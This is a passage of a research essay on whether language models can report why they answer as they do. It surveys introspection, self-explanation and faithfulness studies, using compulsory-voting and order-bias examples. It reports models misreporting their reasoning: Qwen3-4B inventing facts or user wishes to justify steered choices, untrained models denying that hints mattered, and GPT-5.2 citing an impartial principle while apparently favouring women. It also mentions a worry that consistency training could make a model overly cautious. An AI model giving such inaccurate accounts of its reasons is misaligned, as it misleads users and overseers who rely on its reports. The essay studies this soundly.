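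When Singh and colleagues used labels from a direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell nearly to that of always guessing the more common label. This is weaker evidence against introspection in general, because a person who can't report the activity of an arbitrary group of neurons may still know whether she is angry.

A second study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, tests whether models can report how strong competing beliefs are in their internal state. For example, a model that knows the capital of France is Paris reads evidence that it is Rome, then reports the strength of one of the two beliefs. For the true belief, Gemma 3 27B chose the correct level out of three 48% of the time. A classifier that saw only two words, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 57%. The test therefore can't show that the model used anything beyond the words, though the result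 doesn't prove that it used only them.

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text stays the same. But Singh and colleagues object that every injection in Lindsey's experiment also makes the model's state unusual, so a model that can detect only that something is odd would give the same answers as one that can detect tampering with its activations. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with no injection. Four open-weight models often called these trials injections, even after instructions explaining the difference. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey had used, which might do better.

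This failure matters for contested questions because a user may want to know whether a model's answer about voting is its usual view or whether something in the prompt produced it. A model that can't tell an altered input from an altered internal state is unlikely to answer that reliably.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a harder task with some of these objections in mind. The prompt contained ten labelled tokens. The researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't draw on text it had already written. Other researchers had found a general tendency to say yes in simpler versions of the test, but that tendency wouldn't help a model pick the right position out of ten.

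| Model | Named the right position | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The scores overstate how well the models would do with arbitrary concepts, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Performance also varied with the labels. When the ten digits appeared in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

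Zou and colleagues then traced the answers to particular attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. A group of 32 "gate" heads, at most about 4% of the total, affected whether the model reported any injection. One or two "router" heads in a later layer helped determine which position it reported. When the researchers redirected the router heads' attention to a different token, the models tended to report that token's position instead. Interfering with these heads can therefore make the reports false.

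Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an anomaly isn't an alternative to introspection. They count a report as introspective access if an internal change causes it by an internal route and it doesn't merely put the injected concept into words. The disagreement is partly about terms, since Lindsey also suggests anomaly detection as a possible mechanism, and Singh and colleagues accept that he defines introspection more modestly than they do.

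The experiment answers part of the practical objection. When the concept words replaced the labelled tokens in the prompt and nothing was injected, the models didn't reliably report those positions, so a word's meaning alone wasn't enough to produce the reports. But a single word in a list is a much weaker influence than a prompt written to push a model towards a concept. *Latent Introspection* leaves open whether the signal it found would distinguish the two.

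### From noticing a concept to knowing a reason

A mechanism that detects anomalies is poorly suited to detecting order effects. An injected concept stands out because it is abnormal in its context. If a model always adds 0.5 logits to the first option, that bonus is part of its normal processing, so there is no anomaly to detect. A model could therefore detect injections perfectly and still fail to detect that it favours the first option.

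Models may also be unable to report some internal changes. When Zou and colleagues injected random directions as strong as the concepts, the models located them less often than chance. Zou and colleagues cite work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) on which internal representations models can put into words. If the cause of a choice is not one of these, a model asked about it can only guess.

Giving a reason also implies a claim about what would have happened without it, and the turnout test checks that claim. A model could correctly report that the idea of accountability was active while it answered and still be wrong that accountability decided the vote, because many ideas are active at once and only some of them affect the choice. Lindsey's experiments concern single words, and he leaves to future work whether models can introspect on whole statements or on their own preferences. Other researchers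 have asked models how much weight they gave each factor in a decision, which is closer to asking for a reason.

In the earlier steering experiments on tool use, Qwen3-4B often invented facts or user wishes to justify decisions that researchers had steered it into. Nobody had told it that it might be steered, and even Opus 4.1 rarely identified an injected concept without being told that this was possible. In a fairer test, researchers would tell the model that it might be steered, steer it towards compulsory voting in half the runs, and ask whether steering had changed its answer. The text before the answer would be identical in every run. Some runs should use an equally strong steering direction that doesn't affect the answer, so that the model can't pass just by detecting that something unusual happened.

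## Whether models can report what weighed in a decision

A model that can detect an injected word may still be unable to report why it picked an option. The best evidence that models can partly report their reasons comes from experiments in which researchers train a model to have a preference nobody could guess, then ask the model to describe that preference.

### Preferences nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. The options differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. A character always picked the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The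 training examples showed the choices but never the weights.

Suppose there are only two attributes, both scaled from 0 to 1, and Macbeth gives natural light a weight of −60 and quiet a weight of 20. A bright, quiet condo might have 0.8 for light and 0.9 for quiet, and a dark, noisy one 0.3 and 0.2. Their totals are

bright and quiet: −60 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.9 = −30

dark and noisy: −60 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.2 = −14

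Macbeth takes the dark, noisy condo. A model that has learned his taste should accept up to 0.3 less quiet to avoid 0.1 more light. Given enough of the model's choices between condos X and Y, researchers can estimate the weights it is using by fitting

P(X over Y) = s(w(light) × Δlight + w(quiet) × Δquiet)

where each Δ is X's value minus Y's and s is the logistic function.

Plunkett and colleagues did this with 50 new decisions per character. The weights the models used correlated strongly with the intended ones (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini), so the training had worked. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without stating a choice. The reported weights correlated with the weights actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. When they asked the original models, which had not been fine-tuned, the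 correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

That comparison rules out common sense as the source of the accurate reports. Assuming that everyone likes a bright home would give the wrong answer for Macbeth. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices weren't in the conversation.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose dark condos for Macbeth may also have trained it to say that Macbeth likes dark condos, so the report may not draw on the process that makes the choice. Such a report would still be useful, but if this explanation is right, there is less reason to trust reports about influences that affect a model's choices without affecting what it says, as a position bonus might.

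A correlation near 0.5 also means that the reports account for only 25% to 29% of the variation in the weights (the square of the correlation). If weights and reports both followed bell curves, a model would report the direction of a preference correctly about two times in three, compared with one in two by guessing. Measurement error may explain some of the shortfall, since the researchers estimated five weights from 50 choices. But correlation ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still have a correlation of 1.

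Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose considerably, to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation the researchers cite for people is about 0.80.

The improvement also carried over to 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the models, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is encouraging because the models already used these weights. But the weights were no longer random, so another model with similar associations for Jean Valjean might have predicted many of them.

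The experiment gave the model five numbered attributes to consider. On a question like compulsory voting, a model would have to identify the relevant considerations itself before it could report what weighed in its answer.

### Whether a model explains itself better than an outsider

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer three kinds of question about how a network works. The first was what sort of text activates a particular direction inside the network. The second was how the network's output would change if researchers replaced part of its internal state with the state from a different prompt. The third was whether its answer to an exam question with an added hint, such as "Hint: A", would change without the hint, and if so, to what.

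The table gives the share of fully correct answers about Qwen3-8B on the last two tasks.

| Model giving the explanation | Internal state replaced | Hint removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B said in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that removing it would change the answer in about half of cases.

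Qwen's lead over Llama, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access, may only reflect Qwen's closer similarity to the target, since Llama comes from a different model family. They compared more models on the task of describing internal directions, and by one measure close relatives of the target did about as well as the target itself. Qwen3-8B could also answer the hint questions by simulating what it would say without the hint. The researchers kept the target fixed, so the trained model was explaining the version of itself from before training.

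*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage. Its software looks for odd behaviour in real chatbot conversations, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range the code didn't have. When the software renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

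Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether edits like this would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt they hadn't trained on. These included posts from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum with the user's opinion added, which come close to contested questions. But their predictions were only about as good as those of Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the same conversations and had no access to the models' internal states. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict each other from the same evidence, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

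Training can make models better at reporting what influenced them, but this probably does not require special access to their own workings. An accurate report is valuable to someone reading an answer about voting, even if another model could have produced it.

Training on one kind of explanation may not help with others. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) worked with two older models that classified short texts. To find a likely cause for each label, the researchers blanked out each word in turn and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. They then trained the models to name the most influential word, to blank it out, or to replace it so that the label would change. They counted an explanation as faithful if making the edit changed the label.

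When the larger model judged whether tweets were positive or negative, training raised the share of faithful explanations from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming the word and from 30.3% to 59.5% for replacing it. Training on one style of explanation often improved the others, but only naming the word improved reliably on new tasks, by 4 to 7 percentage points for tweets. In a few settings, training made the explanations less faithful.

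The scores were low partly because the test was strict. In a sample of the training data, blanking out the word the researchers had identified as most influential changed the larger model's label only about 30% of the time. The remaining words often supported the same label on their own.

### Asking what would reverse the answer

In a counterfactual check, researchers ask a model for a change that would reverse its answer, make that change, and see whether the answer reverses. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tried this with seven open-weight models. After a model had answered a question, they asked it to rewrite the question so that it would give a specified different answer. They then gave it the rewritten question in a new conversation.

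The results varied by task. On yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant someone a loan, five of the seven models gave the intended answer 84% to 90% of the time, and the other two did so 33% and 37% of the time. On school maths problems, no model exceeded 13%. When the researchers asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to rewrite a problem about a box of sweets so that the answer became 25, it produced one whose correct answer was 22. It then answered 26, which is stronger evidence of poor arithmetic than of poor self-knowledge.

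A high score on the loan decisions doesn't show much self-knowledge either, because a model can reverse a loan decision by making the applicant bankrupt. In a second, more informative version of the test, the researchers asked the models to identify the parts of the text that had caused the decision and change only those. The success rate on yes-or-no decisions fell for all seven models, from 90% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 84% to 60% for Mistral Small. Smaller edits probably explain some of the drop, but Mistral Small's successful edits were the same average size in both versions. Changing only what a model says caused its decision often doesn't reverse it.

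Leaving the earlier conversation in place also changed the results. On the maths problems, Mistral Small's score rose from 0% to 86%, presumably because the model could see the answer it was supposed to reach. A counterfactual check should therefore use a new conversation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in a different way. A second model saw one of the tested model's answers and predicted what it would say about a similar case, first without its explanation and then with it. If explanations are faithful, they should improve these predictions. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that they deliver:

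gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly medical and personal profiles but also moral dilemmas, every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11% to 37%.

The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This test is close to the comparison with a narrator described earlier. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their reasons. This doesn't necessarily contradict Karvonen and colleagues, who had trained their outsider on evidence about the other model's behaviour. An outsider may do worse when it has seen only one answer but catch up once it has studied many.

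Between about 6% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the similar case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of "not taking active measures" when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A preference for saving women explains these two choices better than the impartial-sounding principle does. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

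When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Misleading explanations therefore don't seem to be mainly attempts to hide bias. The models may be bad at describing how they use the most relevant facts.

### A stated reason against a change of order

The same check can reveal a tie-break on a contested question. Suppose a model picks compulsory voting, which was listed first, and gives turnout as the reason. A researcher can run the earlier turnout test and, separately, swap the order of the options.

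The table applies both changes to the two models from the earlier worked example. Each model has a position bonus of 1.5 logits, and their content gaps are 0.2 and 4. Turnout contributes 0.1 to the first gap and 6 to the second, which is only 4 because other considerations favour voluntary voting.

| How often the model picks compulsory voting | Original prompt | Equal turnout | Options swapped |
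|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-break settled by position | 85% | 83% | 21% |
| Stable view resting on turnout | 99.6% | 38% | 92% |

Both models give the same reason, and both usually give the same answer to the original prompt. But removing the stated reason from the prompt hardly changes the first model's answer, while swapping the options usually reverses it. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behaviour if it shifts how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift is 15 points or less. By that standard, the order of the options decided the first model's answer, and turnout decided the second's.

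One could also ask the model directly whether its answer would change if the options were swapped. The first model should answer yes and the second no. This is easier than asking for an open-ended reason, because the question already mentions position. But untrained Qwen3-8B tended to deny that hints mattered, which suggests that some models would answer no whether or not it was true.

The researcher also needs a control, because telling the model to assume equal turnout adds a sentence to the prompt, and any added sentence could shift a close choice. She could instead add an equally long sentence about something irrelevant, such as the colour of the ballot paper, and see whether it has the same effect.

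### When the options are nearly equal

The characters that Plunkett and colleagues invented always had weights for a model to report, but at a near-tie, an accurate list of weights can fail to explain the choice. If two condos score −14.0 and −14.1 for Macbeth, a small preference for the condo listed first could decide which one the model picks. A model that reported −60 for light and 20 for quiet would describe Macbeth's taste correctly but leave out what settled that choice. A full explanation would include that the condos were almost equal and that their order probably decided it.

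The models could not report this, because the experiment asked only about the five attributes. A follow-up could give each character a random bonus for whichever option comes first, then ask about position along with the other attributes. It could also include pairs with nearly equal scores and ask how close each choice was, since a model might learn to report weights well and still call every choice clear.

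Near-ties also make the counterfactual check easier to pass. If a model picks compulsory voting 52% of the time regardless of order, and a researcher runs each version of the prompt once, an edit with no effect will appear to reverse the answer in about half of tests. Almost any stated reason can therefore look decisive. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the related point that both answers and explanations vary between runs, and that a single run is not definitive evidence of faithfulness.

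This complicates the dilemma with the four men and four women. Equal numbers of people die either way, so the choice may have been close, and Mayne and colleagues took only one answer to each version. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but repeated runs would be a better test.

Karvonen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by sampling 30 replies to each version of a prompt. For their main tests, they also filtered out unstable behaviour, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. They say their broad conclusions hold without the filters. But their main results describe behaviour with an identifiable cause, and a model's answer to a contested question may be more like the unstable behaviour they filtered out.

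### Training models to agree with their own accounts

If explanations and behaviour come apart, developers could train models so that they agree. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the case for this, and three of them also worked on the study by Li and colleagues. They point out that ordinary training scores each reply separately. A model that backs compulsory voting in one order and voluntary voting in the other can therefore get full marks for both replies, since each is well argued. They propose also scoring how well replies to related prompts fit together. In one version, training maximizes

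L(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

L(θ) is the ordinary training score for a model with parameters θ, x₁ and x₂ are related prompts, and y₁ and y₂ are the replies. φ scores how consistent the replies are, E is the average over replies, and λ is the weight given to consistency. For the two orders of the voting question, φ could be 0 if the model picks the same policy both times and −1 if it doesn't. In other cases, one of the replies could be the model's description of its own behaviour.

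Training can make a model's description of its behaviour match that behaviour by changing either the description, as Li and colleagues tried to do, or the behaviour. Suppose a model picks compulsory voting because it is listed first, but gives accountability as its reason. Changing the description would mean teaching the model to say that the order decided its answer, while changing the behaviour would mean teaching it to pick compulsory voting in either order and to change its answer when accountability doesn't favour either system.

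After the second kind of training, the model's explanation would pass the counterfactual check because it would be true of the new behaviour, although it was false when the model first gave it. Training would have turned a tie-break into a stable view, and the model might favour compulsory voting only because that option happened to come first. Developers may reasonably want models to have stable views, but this one wouldn't show what the model favoured before training.

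Training may also produce explanations that are consistent but not faithful, depending on what φ compares. If it compares explanations only with each other, a model that always cites accountability gets a perfect score even if it still chooses by position. If φ relies on people's judgments, it may reward explanations that only sound right. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that plausible reasons easily persuade people, and that consistent behaviour and explanations don't guarantee honesty. They also warn that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming overly cautious, for instance by answering every question about voting with a survey of both sides. They suggest combining consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific replies.

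The results of Karvonen and colleagues support scoring a model's account against measured behaviour. Training models to predict the measured effects of edits worked well on new kinds of prompt, but training them to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. The explanations helped weak models predict the trained model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about what would change its answer were often wrong.

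Even training on measured effects could teach a model to report only the influences covered in training. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts in which a training method improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints, but by only 2 points on a more general set of questions. A model trained to report the effect of a professor's opinion may therefore need a separate test of whether it can report the effect of option order.
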